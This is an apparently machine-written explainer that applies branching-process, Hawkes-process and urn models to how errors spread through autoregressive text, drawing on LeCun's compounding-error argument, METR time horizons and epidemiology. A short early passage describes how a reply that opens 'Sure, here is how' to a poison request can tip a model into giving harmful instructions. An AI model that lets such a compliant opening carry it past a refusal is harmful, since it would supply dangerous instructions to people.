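# Branching process models of error propagation in autoregressive text generation

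## How one token affects the rest of a generated text

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text one small piece, or token, at a time and takes everything it has already produced as input for the next token. A mistake near the start therefore remains in the input for the rest of the text and can lead to further mistakes. A branching process is a mathematical model of a population whose members each leave a random number of descendants. Here the members are errors, and an error's descendants are the later errors it causes. Few researchers have applied branching processes to generated text directly, so most of the evidence comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

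### Writing one token at a time

An autoregressive language model writes text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary from the context, which is the user's request plus whatever the model has written so far. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as classification with the whole vocabulary as the set of possible labels. A sampling step then picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one. The program adds that token to the context and repeats the process. Generation stops when the sampling step picks a special end-of-sequence token, as *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) states in its formal definition.

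Researchers call a model of this kind autoregressive. The probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the earlier tokens, and this is the whole route by which one token affects the rest.

The generation loop never deletes a token. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation, since the model cannot roll back an early error. The token stays, but the model can counteract its effect by later writing "no, that is wrong" and giving a different figure. The context then holds both the mistake and the correction.

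Two kinds of output come up often in this subject. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and developers train models to refuse dangerous requests.

The first example is a chain of thought about a school that buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils at 50 cents a pencil and shares them equally among 12 classes. The correct figures are 408 pencils, $204 and 34 pencils per class. If the model writes 398 for the number of pencils, its next lines give a cost of $199 and a share of 33.17 pencils, both calculated correctly from the wrong number. If it then prices each class's share, it gets $16.58 instead of $17. The original mistake has caused two errors directly and a third indirectly, through the share. But a share of 33.17 pencils is also a clue that something has gone wrong, and the model may go back and recompute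 17 × 24 in the next line.

The first words of a reply can affect whether a model refuses a request. For example, a user might ask how to make a poison, and the reply might begin "Sure, here is how". None of these words is dangerous in itself, but in ordinary writing such an opening usually comes before instructions, so it makes instructions the more likely continuation. The model may go on to supply them, or it may stop after a sentence and refuse.

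The 398 and the "Sure" are both bad tokens, meaning generated tokens (or the short spans they belong to) that are wrong or unsafe by some stated standard. The standard must be stated because the same text can meet one standard and fail another. For example, 33.17 is the correct result of the division but the wrong answer to the question about pencils, and "Sure" is unsafe only if the standard covers the opening of a harmful reply as well as its contents.

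A wrong number can cause later errors in more than one way. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), two models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they generated the whole number themselves. They did better, and put more probability on the right digit, when the experimenters supplied the correct earlier digits, even though the last digit in a multiplication depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The paper suggests that a model may also infer from its own wrong digits that the text is a piece of incorrect work, and continue it with more errors. The experiment shows the dependence but doesn't establish the reason for it. If the suggestion is right, an error can cause later errors that have no logical connection with it.

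### Teacher forcing and free running

One possible reason a model copes badly with its own mistakes is how it was trained. In basic training, the model predicts each next token of a text that people wrote and is penalized when it gives the true token a low probability. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model makes each prediction from the true text, whatever it predicted before. If the training text contains the pencil problem and the model gives 398 the highest probability, it is penalized at that point and then predicts the following token from a context that contains 408. In free running, which is how the model is used after training, there is no true text, so it continues from its own samples, including 398.

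*A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) identifies the mismatch between training and generation as the major weakness of autoregressive models, because training penalizes only errors in predicting the next step, while small errors compound in the context once the model runs freely. In 2015, Bengio and co-workers proposed feeding the model some of its own predictions during training as an early remedy. However, after the model has produced several tokens of its own, the original text may no longer supply the right target. For example, if the model has mistakenly written 398 pencils, the target "34 per class" is true but does not follow from that number, while "33.17" follows but is false. Developers now also train models on complete answers that the models generate themselves, so current systems are exposed to their own mistakes before release, though basic training still uses correct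 text.

The error rate also differs between the two conditions. Under teacher forcing, it includes only the errors that a model makes after a correct beginning. In free running, it also includes errors caused by earlier errors. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality exposure bias, and measurements of its size differ.

### The constant-rate argument

If bad tokens spoil what comes after them, long texts look hopeless. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, put this worry into a line of algebra on a slide for a talk at MIT. LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Meta, drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with a much smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

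P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1%, a text of 100 tokens comes out fully correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Putting other values into the same formula shows how hard it bites:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
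| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun granted that training can make e smaller but denied that it can remove the problem, in a thread reposted on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"). He used the slide again in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, and was still calling these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

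*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), a blog post from May 2026, is the most careful short treatment of this idea. It traces the idea to a 2022 position paper by LeCun and calculates that the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 at 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra but objects to the assumptions behind it. Besides a constant error rate at every position, the argument makes two assumptions about what happens after a mistake.

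The formula (1 − e)^n for the chance that a text of n tokens has no errors usually assumes independence, meaning that an error at one token doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. It holds without this assumption if e is the error rate on text that has been correct so far, because only the first error matters. But if errors cause further errors, the formula can be badly wrong when e is the average error rate across all generated tokens. Suppose 1% of all tokens are bad, but they come in bursts of ten, each started by a single error. Bursts then start at only 0.1% of tokens, and a text of 100 tokens has about a 90% chance of being error-free, rather than the 37% the formula gives with e = 1%. The bad tokens are concentrated in a few texts.

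The other assumption is that errors are never repaired, so a text that leaves the tree of correct answers never returns. Whether a text has left the tree depends on what counts as correct. A chain of thought may contain a wrong value, 398, followed by a recalculation that leads to the right answer, 34 pencils per class. This text has left the tree if every token must be right, but not if only the final answer matters. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a similarly loose standard, accepting any output within a chosen distance of a reference output. For computer code, the distance can be the number of failed tests.

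Critics challenged the second assumption early. In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant noted that a model can revise a wrong answer in its working, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that multi-page outputs stay coherent and that models routinely correct themselves mid-text, neither of which fits a uniform error rate. It proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. These observations refute the claim that errors can only accumulate, but they don't establish how often models succeed in correcting them.

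Miranda proposes to settle the question by plotting success against length for a real system and checking whether the constant-rate curve fits better or worse than a model in which a text can recover from errors. The post describes this test but reports no results. It also draws a distinction that people often overlook, between a model writing alone and a model working with a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a proof. A verifier that rejects a bad step lets the system try again, so a correction made this way is little evidence of what the model would have done alone.

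### How the argument has fared

It has done badly as a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. METR's newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the best models now finish tasks that take a person several working days.

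LeCun's concession about training allows that e could have become very small. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time would need an e of about 7 in a million, and if token counts grow in proportion to the time a human would take, e would have to halve every 3.6 months. An e this small would measure how often the model makes a mistake that is never corrected, rather than how often it makes any mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, as the typical long task, and an agent does not get through hours of that without wrong turns.

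The pattern of failures fits a constant error rate even less well. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If failures came from random slips at one fixed rate per minute of work, all six runs should agree on at most about 7% of such tasks (this calculation is not METR's, but it follows from the formula). They agreed on about two thirds, far more than a single rate could produce. The outcome therefore depends mostly on which task the agent faces and comparatively little on luck during the run, a pattern that error rates differing from task to task could produce.

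Fithian (2026) reports similar evidence in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. If the failure rate per minute of task length were constant, a system that succeeds on 90% of three-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of thirty-minute ones.

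None of this evidence is a clean test of generated text. Human minutes are a poor stand-in for tokens, and the horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time moved by less than 10%. METR's agents also have tools that let them run their code and see it fail, which makes them systems with a verifier in Miranda's sense. Results are weaker where no such check exists. By Faisal's account, METR asked models to design evaluations that its staff could use, and none of the designs was good enough.

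A model's error rate is not enough to predict how an error affects the rest of a text. Two models might make errors equally often, but after writing that 17 × 24 is 398, one might recompute the product a line later while the other bases a page of calculations on the wrong figure. The constant-rate argument cannot distinguish these models because it stops counting at the first error. Distinguishing them requires an estimate of how many further errors one error causes on average, which raises the question of whether it matters if that number exceeds 1.

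## The branching process and its threshold

If each error causes fewer than one further error on average, which is the threshold, every line of errors eventually ends. If the average is above one, some lines end and others grow for as long as there is text. The mathematics began with the study of surnames. In 1873 Francis Galton asked in the *Educational Times* how likely a British noble surname was to die out if each man leaves a random number of sons. Henry William Watson found the right equation within a year but wrongly concluded that every surname must disappear, as *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits* (2015) recounts. Bienaymé had considered a similar problem in 1845 and knew the right answer.

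### Errors as a population

A Galton–Watson process starts with one individual, which makes up generation 0. Each individual leaves a random number of offspring, with probability p₀ of leaving none, p₁ of leaving one, and so on. These probabilities are the same for everybody, and no individual's number depends on anybody else's. If Z_d is the size of generation d, the next generation is the sum of that many independent draws:

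Z_{d+1} = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_{Z_d}

The average number of offspring is R = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, the reproduction number.

In text, the individuals are errors. In the pencil problem, the 398 is a root error, meaning that no earlier error caused it. It has two offspring, the wrong cost and the wrong share, and the share has one of its own, the wrong price. Generations count causal links, not positions in the text, so an error's offspring may appear in the next token or three pages later. The memory kernel separately describes how an error's effect changes with distance. R is unrelated to the "branching factor" that Yang, Li and Holtzman measure in language models, which is the number of plausible next tokens.

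Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply branching processes directly to generated text in *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), one of the few papers to do so. They sort the mistakes in a model's reasoning into family trees, each starting from a root error, and analyze the trees as Galton–Watson processes that stop after a limited number of generations.

### The average size of a line

If one generation contains z errors, the next contains zR on average. The mean therefore gets multiplied by R at every generation, and since the process starts with one error,

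E[Z_d] = R^d

Adding up the generations gives the mean number of errors in the whole line, including the root. When R is below 1 the sum is finite:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

A root error and its descendants total 5 errors on average at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. Small changes in R have a large effect near the threshold. Lowering R from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the average total, while lowering it from 0.15 to 0.1 barely changes it.

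These averages hide a wide spread. Roch (2023), in *Branching processes*, a chapter of a probability textbook, gives the full distribution of the total size W:

P(W = n) = (1/n) × P(X₁ + … + Xₙ = n − 1)

The n − 1 appears because a finished line of n errors contains exactly n − 1 offspring, everyone except the root. The factor 1/n removes the sequences of draws in which the line would have ended earlier. Suppose the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, as it does when an error has many separate chances to cause another and each chance is small. Then at R = 0.95 the average line contains 20 errors, but few lines are close to that size, since about 39% of root errors cause no others and about 4% lead to more than 100.

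A long text has more than one root error, since a model can make a fresh mistake at any point. In the theory of populations these newcomers are immigrants. If each generation receives Y immigrants on average and R is below 1, the population settles at a mean of Y/(1 − R), according to *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017). The same reasoning works per token. If fresh errors start at a rate of ν per token and each brings a line of 1/(1 − R) errors, the total error rate in a long text is

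ν/(1 − R)

The earlier example, in which bad tokens came in bursts of ten, corresponds to an R of 0.9. A developer could halve the error rate in that example by halving the number of fresh errors, or by keeping that number the same and lowering R to 0.8. If a new model has a lower error rate on free-running text, the developer cannot tell from that rate alone which of the two changed.

### Tokens, steps and turns

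R, the average number of offspring, means little unless we specify what counts as one individual. A wrong line of working may contain several bad tokens, and a wrong turn in a conversation may contain several wrong lines, so counting tokens, lines or turns can give different values of R. An infected person similarly infects some people at home and others outside, and epidemiologists can count either infected people or infected households.

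Ball, Pellis and Trapman (2014), in *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures II*, compare the resulting numbers. Let each case infect μ_G people outside the home on average, and let the first case in a home lead to μ_H further cases there. Then, if all households are the same size,

R per household = μ_G (1 + μ_H)

R per person = μ_G + μ_H/(1 + μ_H)

The household model carries over to generated text, with bad tokens in place of people and steps of working in place of households. In a made-up example, each bad token causes 0.25 errors in other steps, and the first bad token in a step leads to two more in the same step. R is then 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 per step and 0.25 + 2/3, or about 0.92, per token. Both values describe the same damage. The per-step R gives 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 bad steps of three bad tokens each, and the per-token R gives 12 bad tokens.

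Ball and colleagues prove that the two numbers always cross 1 together, and that the household number is always further from 1. If each bad token causes 0.4 errors in other steps instead of 0.25, R is 1.2 per step and 1.07 per token. This result depends on both counts including the same errors. A misspelled name could spread through a whole text without making any conclusion wrong, and R would then be above 1 if we count bad tokens and perhaps well below 1 if we count wrong conclusions.

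*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports step-level error rates for models tracking the state of a puzzle through a sequence of moves. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If the earlier error caused the whole difference and affected only the next step, R would be only about 0.06 per step. That estimate could be too high, because hard problems produce errors at neighboring steps even if no error causes another, or too low, because a wrong state can mislead the model several steps later.

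### Why the threshold is at 1

Let q be the extinction probability, the chance that the line started by one error eventually ends. The line ends if the lines of all its offspring end. With k offspring, which act independently, that has probability q^k, and averaging over the possible values of k gives Watson's equation:

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + … = f(q)

Mathematicians call f the generating function of the offspring distribution. The equation always has the solution q = 1, because the probabilities add up to 1, and it may also have a smaller solution.

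For example, suppose that an error causes two further errors with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so that R = 1.2. The equation q = f(q) is then q = 0.4 + 0.6q², and its solutions are 2/3 and 1. The probability that the line has ended by generation 1 is 0.4, the chance that the root has no offspring. Putting each value into f gives the next, so the probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.496 by generation 2 and about 0.548 by generation 3. The values keep rising toward 2/3 but never pass it, because f is an increasing function and any number below 2/3 gives a result below f(2/3) = 2/3. The extinction probability is therefore 2/3, the smaller solution, and not 1, the solution Watson mistakenly took. This means that a third of root errors start a line that never ends.

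If the chance of two offspring is only 0.4, then R = 0.8 and the equation becomes q = 0.6 + 0.4q². Its solutions are 1 and 1.5. A probability cannot exceed 1, so q = 1 and extinction is certain.

The same thing happens with other offspring distributions, and the notebook page *Branching Processes* (2007) explains why with a graph of f. The curve starts at height p₀ above zero, bends upward, and reaches height 1 at q = 1. Its slope there is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, which is R. The solutions of q = f(q) are where the curve meets the diagonal. If R is above 1, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at q = 1, so it must lie below the diagonal just before that point. Since it began above the diagonal, it must have crossed in between, and q is less than 1. If R is 1 or less, the curve stays above the diagonal until q = 1, so there is no smaller solution.

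When R is below 1, a shorter argument shows that the errors eventually die out. The chance that generation d contains any errors is at most the average number it contains, which is R^d. At R = 0.8, that average falls to about 0.01 by generation 20.

When R = 1, extinction is certain (unless every error causes exactly one other), yet the mean size of every generation stays at 1 and the mean total number of errors is infinite. Fewer and fewer cascades survive, but the surviving ones grow enough to keep the mean constant.

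The probability that a root error takes off, meaning that it starts a line of errors that never ends, rises gradually from zero as R passes 1. With Poisson offspring, it is only about 2% at R = 1.01.

### Uneven offspring and rare derailments

The threshold depends only on the average number of offspring, but the chance of take-off above it depends on the whole distribution. For Poisson offspring, Roch shows that the chance of take-off, s = 1 − q, solves

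s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

At R = 1.2 the solution is about 0.31, so 31% of root errors take off and 69% die out.

Errors in text are probably less alike than this assumes. Most typing slips cause nothing, while a wrong figure in the first line of a calculation can spoil every line below it. Epidemiologists describe such populations, in which a few "super-spreaders" cause most infections, with the negative binomial distribution. It has the mean R and a second parameter, the dispersion a, and the smaller a is, the more uneven the offspring. Its generating function is

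f(q) = (1 + R(1 − q)/a)^(−a)

With the mean R still at 1.2 and the dispersion set to 0.1, 77% of errors have no offspring, and the remaining 23% have more than five each on average. Solving q = f(q) gives a take-off probability of about 3%, a tenth of the Poisson figure. The probability is this low because a line survives its early generations only if it includes a super-spreader soon enough, and most lines die out first.

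Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, compare the 1966 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham with the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore. Both had a reproduction number of about 1.6, but their dispersions were 0.65 and 0.16 respectively. They estimate that a major outbreak was 99.9% certain once there were about 9 infections for smallpox, compared with 27 for SARS.

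If a model recovers from nearly all its errors and only occasionally goes badly wrong, R could be above or below 1. It might be 1.2 with very uneven offspring, in which case about 4% of root errors start lines that can continue indefinitely. At R = 0.95 with Poisson offspring, 4% of root errors lead to more than 100 others, but every line ends if the text is long enough. A text of a few thousand tokens may be too short to show the difference.

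The derailments that do occur in the uneven process are severe. The average size of generation d is still R^d, and since most lines contribute nothing to it, the surviving lines must be much larger than average. At R = 1.2, they are eventually about 31 times as large as the average, compared with about 3 times for Poisson offspring.

Studying only the errors that died out can lead a researcher to underestimate R. Roch proves that a process with R above 1, restricted to the lines that die out, has exactly the same distribution as another process with R below 1. For Poisson offspring with R = 1.2, the second process has an R of about 0.82. A researcher who discards every text that degenerated into nonsense would measure 0.82 and conclude that errors always die out in this model, when 31% of them do not. Even a single finished tree has this bias. A tree of n errors has n − 1 offspring, an average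 of (n − 1)/n per error, which is less than 1. The pencil example has four errors and three offspring, an average of 0.75.

### Several bad tokens at once

If a text contains k bad tokens whose lines develop independently, they all die out with probability

q^k

and at least one takes off with probability 1 − q^k. Below the threshold q is 1, so the number of bad tokens affects how much damage they do but not whether it ends. Above the threshold, numbers matter a great deal, and how much depends again on the offspring distribution. The geometric distribution in the table is the negative binomial with a dispersion of 1, for which q is simply 1/R. This is the standard case of Hartfield and Alizon. All three rows have R = 1.2.

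| Offspring distribution | Errors with no offspring | Roots that take off | Roots needed for a 50% chance of take-off | Roots needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 30% | 31% | 2 | 8 |
| Geometric | 45% | 17% | 4 | 17 |
| Negative binomial, dispersion 0.1 | 77% | 3% | 22 | 93 |

A long text keeps producing new root errors, and each one could start a cascade that never dies out. If a root error occurs once per 1,000 tokens, the first to start such a cascade comes after about 3,200 tokens on average in the Poisson case and about 31,000 in the uneven case. A model of the uneven kind would look safe in short tests but fail regularly on long tasks.

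The rule broadly fits one set of data, from the return of students to British universities in the autumn of 2020. *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students* compared the share of universities that had an outbreak with the number of infected students expected to arrive at each. The pattern matched an extinction probability of about 0.958 per infected arrival, at which 16 infected arrivals give about even odds of an outbreak.

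In text, it is hard to decide what k is. The opening "Sure, here is how" contains several tokens, but they form one phrase with one effect, so counting each word as a separate root would greatly overestimate the chance of take-off. Similarly, ten wrong figures that all follow from one misread question are offspring of a single root, and all ten lines of descent may end together if the model rereads the question.

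### Where text strains the assumptions

The formulas assume that lines of errors are independent, that every error's number of offspring follows the same distribution, and that the number of errors can grow without limit.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Two earlier errors can jointly cause a third that neither would have caused alone, but a branching process allows each error only one parent. Corrections also break independence, because recomputing 17 × 24 removes the source of both the wrong cost and the wrong share at the same time. And if a model treats its own wrong digits as a sign that the text is incorrect work, as the arithmetic experiments suggested it might, later errors would cause more new errors than earlier ones. R would then rise as errors accumulate, and a line of errors could start below the threshold and end up above it.

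Differences between errors are easier to accommodate, at least when the errors fall into recognizable types. In a multitype process, each type has its own average number of offspring of every type, and these averages form a matrix. Roch shows that the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the population multiplies per generation in the long run, takes the place of R. For example, suppose a slip causes on average 0.5 further slips and 0.1 misconceptions, while a misconception causes 2 slips and 0.6 further misconceptions. The largest eigenvalue is 1, so the process is at the threshold, even though four in five errors are slips, which average only 0.6 offspring each. Correcting misconceptions would therefore prevent far more errors than their share of the total suggests.

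An average R can mislead if conditions vary in unknown ways. Suppose R is 0.5 in half of all texts, which are on easy subjects, and 1.4 in the other half. Errors die out quickly in the easy texts but can keep multiplying in the hard ones. The average R is 0.95, and if R had that value in every text, every line of errors would end, after 20 errors on average. Variation over time can mislead as well. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R₀ below one* (2021) studies branching processes in fluctuating conditions and finds that simple approximations can predict decline where a more detailed calculation shows growth.

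The assumption of unlimited room is false for text. Every text ends, so an error in the last line has no time to cause others. There is also saturation, because once most of the tokens are bad, few good ones are left to spoil. "Taking off" in a real text can therefore only mean that the line of errors reaches some chosen size or is still going when the text stops, and the choice affects the result. The university study set the cutoff for an outbreak at 200 cases. With a cutoff of 400, the fitted extinction probability rose from 0.958 to 0.979, which halves the estimated chance that one infected student starts an outbreak.

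## Long memory, limited length and saturation

A Galton–Watson process represents which error caused which, but not where each error occurs in the text. Once the model includes positions, R can depend on how much text remains, and the threshold at 1 can become less sharp or stop being meaningful.

### Adding positions to the model

In 1971 the statistician Alan Hawkes described a process in which each event raises the rate of further events for a while. Seismologists took it up as a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks, and Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review its many later uses. For text, let X_t be 1 if token t is bad and 0 if it is good. Given everything written so far, the chance that token t is bad is

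P(X_t = 1) = ν + φ(1)X_{t−1} + φ(2)X_{t−2} + … + φ(t−1)X₁

The base rate ν is the chance of a fresh error, and the memory kernel φ(k) is the amount by which an error raises the chance of another error k tokens later. Wang (2020), in *Limit theorems for a discrete-time marked Hawkes process*, describes this version, which allows at most one event per position. The sum of ν and all the values of φ must be less than 1 so that the formula gives a valid probability even if every earlier token was an error.

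The reproduction number is the sum of the kernel. An error has φ(1) offspring on average at the next token, φ(2) at the one after that, and so on, which gives

R = φ(1) + φ(2) + φ(3) + …

Suppose an error raises the chance of another by 8 percentage points at the next token, and this effect shrinks by a tenth with each further token. Then R = 0.08/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8.

The long-run error rate μ is ν/(1 − R), as in the branching process with immigrants, because each token's chance of being bad is ν for fresh errors plus Rμ for the offspring of earlier ones. Wang also shows, for a more general version, that the average error rate never exceeds μ. If the rate at every earlier position is at most μ, the rate at the next one is at most ν + Rμ, which equals μ. The rate therefore starts at ν and rises toward μ. With R = 0.8 and ν = 0.1%, μ is 0.5%.

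Because errors come in bursts, texts of the same length can differ widely in how many they contain. At an error rate of 0.5%, a text of 10,000 tokens contains 50 bad tokens on average. If errors were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7. The central limit theorem that Wang quotes for this process gives a standard deviation of about 35 when R is 0.8.

Kernels with the same R can have very different shapes. An error that raises the chance of another by 0.08 percentage points at each of the next 1,000 tokens also has R = 0.8. Its offspring are scattered over several pages, whereas half of the offspring in the first example appear within seven tokens. Laub and colleagues also describe kernels that peak after a delay, which would suit a wrong figure that appears in the introduction and again only in the conclusion. Choosing among these shapes for real text requires fitting them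 to recorded errors.

### An influence that never fades

A bad token stays in the context, so perhaps its influence lasts as long as the text does. In the extreme case φ(k) is a constant c at every distance, and only the number of earlier errors matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, make this assumption about the steps of a chain of thought. If p_t is the average error rate at step t, then

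p_t = ν + c(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_{t−1})

Subtracting the same equation for step t − 1 removes everything except the newest term, which leaves p_t − p_{t−1} = c × p_{t−1}. Each step's error rate is therefore 1 + c times the previous one, and

p_t = ν(1 + c)^(t−1)

The growth is exponential however small c is. The same formula applies to tokens. With made-up values of c = 0.002 and a base rate of 0.1%, the error rate doubles about every 350 tokens. It reaches 0.7% at token 1,000 and 5% at token 2,000. The formula must fail before token 3,500, because by then it would give an error rate above 100%. Liu and colleagues call the formula a "qualitative approximation" and did not fit it to data. They acknowledge that steps differ in difficulty, that errors can interact in more complicated ways, and that a model's attention to distant text partly decays.

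With this kernel, R depends on the remaining length. An error with m tokens still to come has cm offspring on average, so with c = 0.002, R exceeds 1 when more than 500 tokens remain. In a text of 2,000 tokens, an error at the start has an average of 4 offspring, one at the midpoint has 2, and one at token 1,900 has 0.2.

However, an R above 1 no longer means that errors can multiply without end. Each offspring has less text ahead of it than its parent had, and so leaves fewer offspring of its own. An error at the start of the 2,000-token text has on average 4 offspring in the first generation, 8 in the second, about 10.7 in each of the next two and 8.5 in the fifth, after which the numbers keep falling. The whole line, including the root, has a mean size of

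(1 + c)^m

This comes to about 54 errors with 2,000 tokens left and 2.7 with 500 left, where R is exactly 1. An ordinary branching process with R = 1 has an infinite expected total, but here the expected number of errors grows smoothly with the remaining length, without a jump at 500 tokens.

Taken literally, a kernel that never fades is hard to reconcile with what models can do now. For an early error in a text of 100,000 tokens to lead to no more than about two others, c would have to be around 1 in 100,000. Agents complete tasks that take a person several working days, so the influence of most errors must either be tiny or end.

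An error's influence can end when the model corrects it. In *An Ephemerally Self-Exciting Point Process*, Daw and Pender (2020) study events that raise the rate of further events by a fixed amount for a random time, as a patient spreads a disease only while contagious. In text, a bad token might raise the chance of an error at each later token by c until the model corrects it. If that takes T tokens on average, then R = cT. With c = 0.002, R is 0.8 if corrections take 400 tokens and 1.2 if they take 600. Halving the time to correction therefore reduces R as much as halving c. Random correction times also make the number of offspring vary more, because the errors that survive longest cause the most others. If the model is equally likely to make the correction at every token, the number of offspring is roughly geometric, and errors are less likely to take off than they would be with Poisson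 offspring and the same R.

The influence of an error can also fade, but too slowly for R to be finite. Under Omori's law of 1894, the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the earthquake, and the sum of such a kernel has no limit. Seismologists later made the rate in the law fall faster, so the sum is finite. In text, a kernel of 0.2/(k + 10) would raise the next token's chance of error by less than 2 percentage points, yet R would pass 1 with about 1,500 tokens remaining. Doubling the remaining length would then add only 0.14 to R, whereas it would double R if the influence never faded. A researcher who measured the kernel over only a few hundred tokens could easily confuse these two cases.

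### How a short text blurs the threshold

Even when R has a single value, the threshold is sharp only if lines of errors can continue forever. If a text has room for L generations, the mean number of errors per root is 1 + R + R² + … + R^L. The table compares values of R just below, at and just above the threshold, with Poisson offspring.

| R | Errors per root after 10 generations | Errors per root after 100 generations | Lines still active at generation 10 | Lines still active at generation 100 |
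|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.6 | 20 | 12% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | 16% | 2% |
| 1.05 | 14.2 | about 2,700 | 20% | 9% |

The difference between R = 0.95 and R = 1.05 is enormous after 100 generations. After ten, the two processes have produced 8.6 and 14.2 errors per root, respectively, and a reader could not tell from these figures that the first must die out while the second could continue indefinitely. Even at R = 1.05, more than half of the lines still active at generation 10 will eventually end.

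Garcia-Millan, Font-Clos and Corral (2014), in *Finite-size scaling of survival probability in branching processes*, worked out how wide the blurred region is. Near the threshold, the chance that a line is still active after L generations is

(1/(σ²L)) × 2y/(1 − e^(−y)), with y = L(R − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the number of offspring at the threshold. What matters is therefore the distance of R from 1 multiplied by the number of generations. With ten generations the transition is spread over values of R from about 0.9 to 1.1, and with a hundred it runs from about 0.99 to 1.01. At R = 1 the formula reduces to 2/(σ²L), so uneven offspring, which have a larger variance, make survival less likely.

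The formula is meant for large L, but *Exact derivation of a finite-size-scaling law and corrections to scaling* (2016) reports that such predictions also work for rather small systems at some distance from the threshold. For ten generations the formula is only approximate, giving 20% at R = 1 with Poisson offspring, where the exact value is 16%.

The number of generations that fit into a text depends on the kernel. In the example where the effect shrinks by a tenth per token, an error and its offspring are 10 tokens apart on average, so a text of 1,000 tokens has room for about 100 generations. If the influence is instead spread evenly over the next 1,000 tokens, the average gap is 500 tokens and there is room for about two. With R at 1.05, errors could spread through much of the text under the first kernel but would barely multiply under the second. Most errors under the second kernel would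 average fewer than 1.05 offspring, because the text would end before their influence did.

### When most of the text is already bad

In the formulas so far, each error adds a fixed amount to the chance of the next, so enough errors would push the total above 1. One remedy, which Laub and colleagues describe for Hawkes processes in general, is to pass the sum through a curve that levels off. In a simpler version for text, the next token is bad with probability g(f), where f is the fraction of earlier tokens that are bad and g is some curve.

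This assumption suits some errors better than others. If a model treats its own mistakes as evidence that the text is error-prone, the fraction of lines with mistakes should matter, because one mistake in ten lines is fairly strong evidence and one in a thousand is weak. The assumption is less suitable when later lines reuse a wrong figure, because that single error can make all of them wrong however much correct text surrounds it.

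Mathematicians study the same process as an urn to which someone adds one ball at a time, red or black, with a probability that depends on the fraction of red balls already there. After t tokens, the next one changes f by an average of

(g(f) − f)/(t + 1)

The fraction f therefore tends to rise where the curve g lies above the diagonal and to fall where it lies below, in steps that get smaller as the text grows. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, proved that if g is continuous, f always settles at a value where the curve meets the diagonal, so that g(f) = f. If g also stays strictly between 0 and 1, f has a positive chance of settling at any such point where the slope of g is below 1, and no chance where the slope is above 1. Small deviations shrink when the slope is below 1, because the curve lies under the diagonal just to the right of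 the crossing and over it just to the left. When the slope is above 1 they grow, and randomness in the process keeps f from staying at the point, as Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

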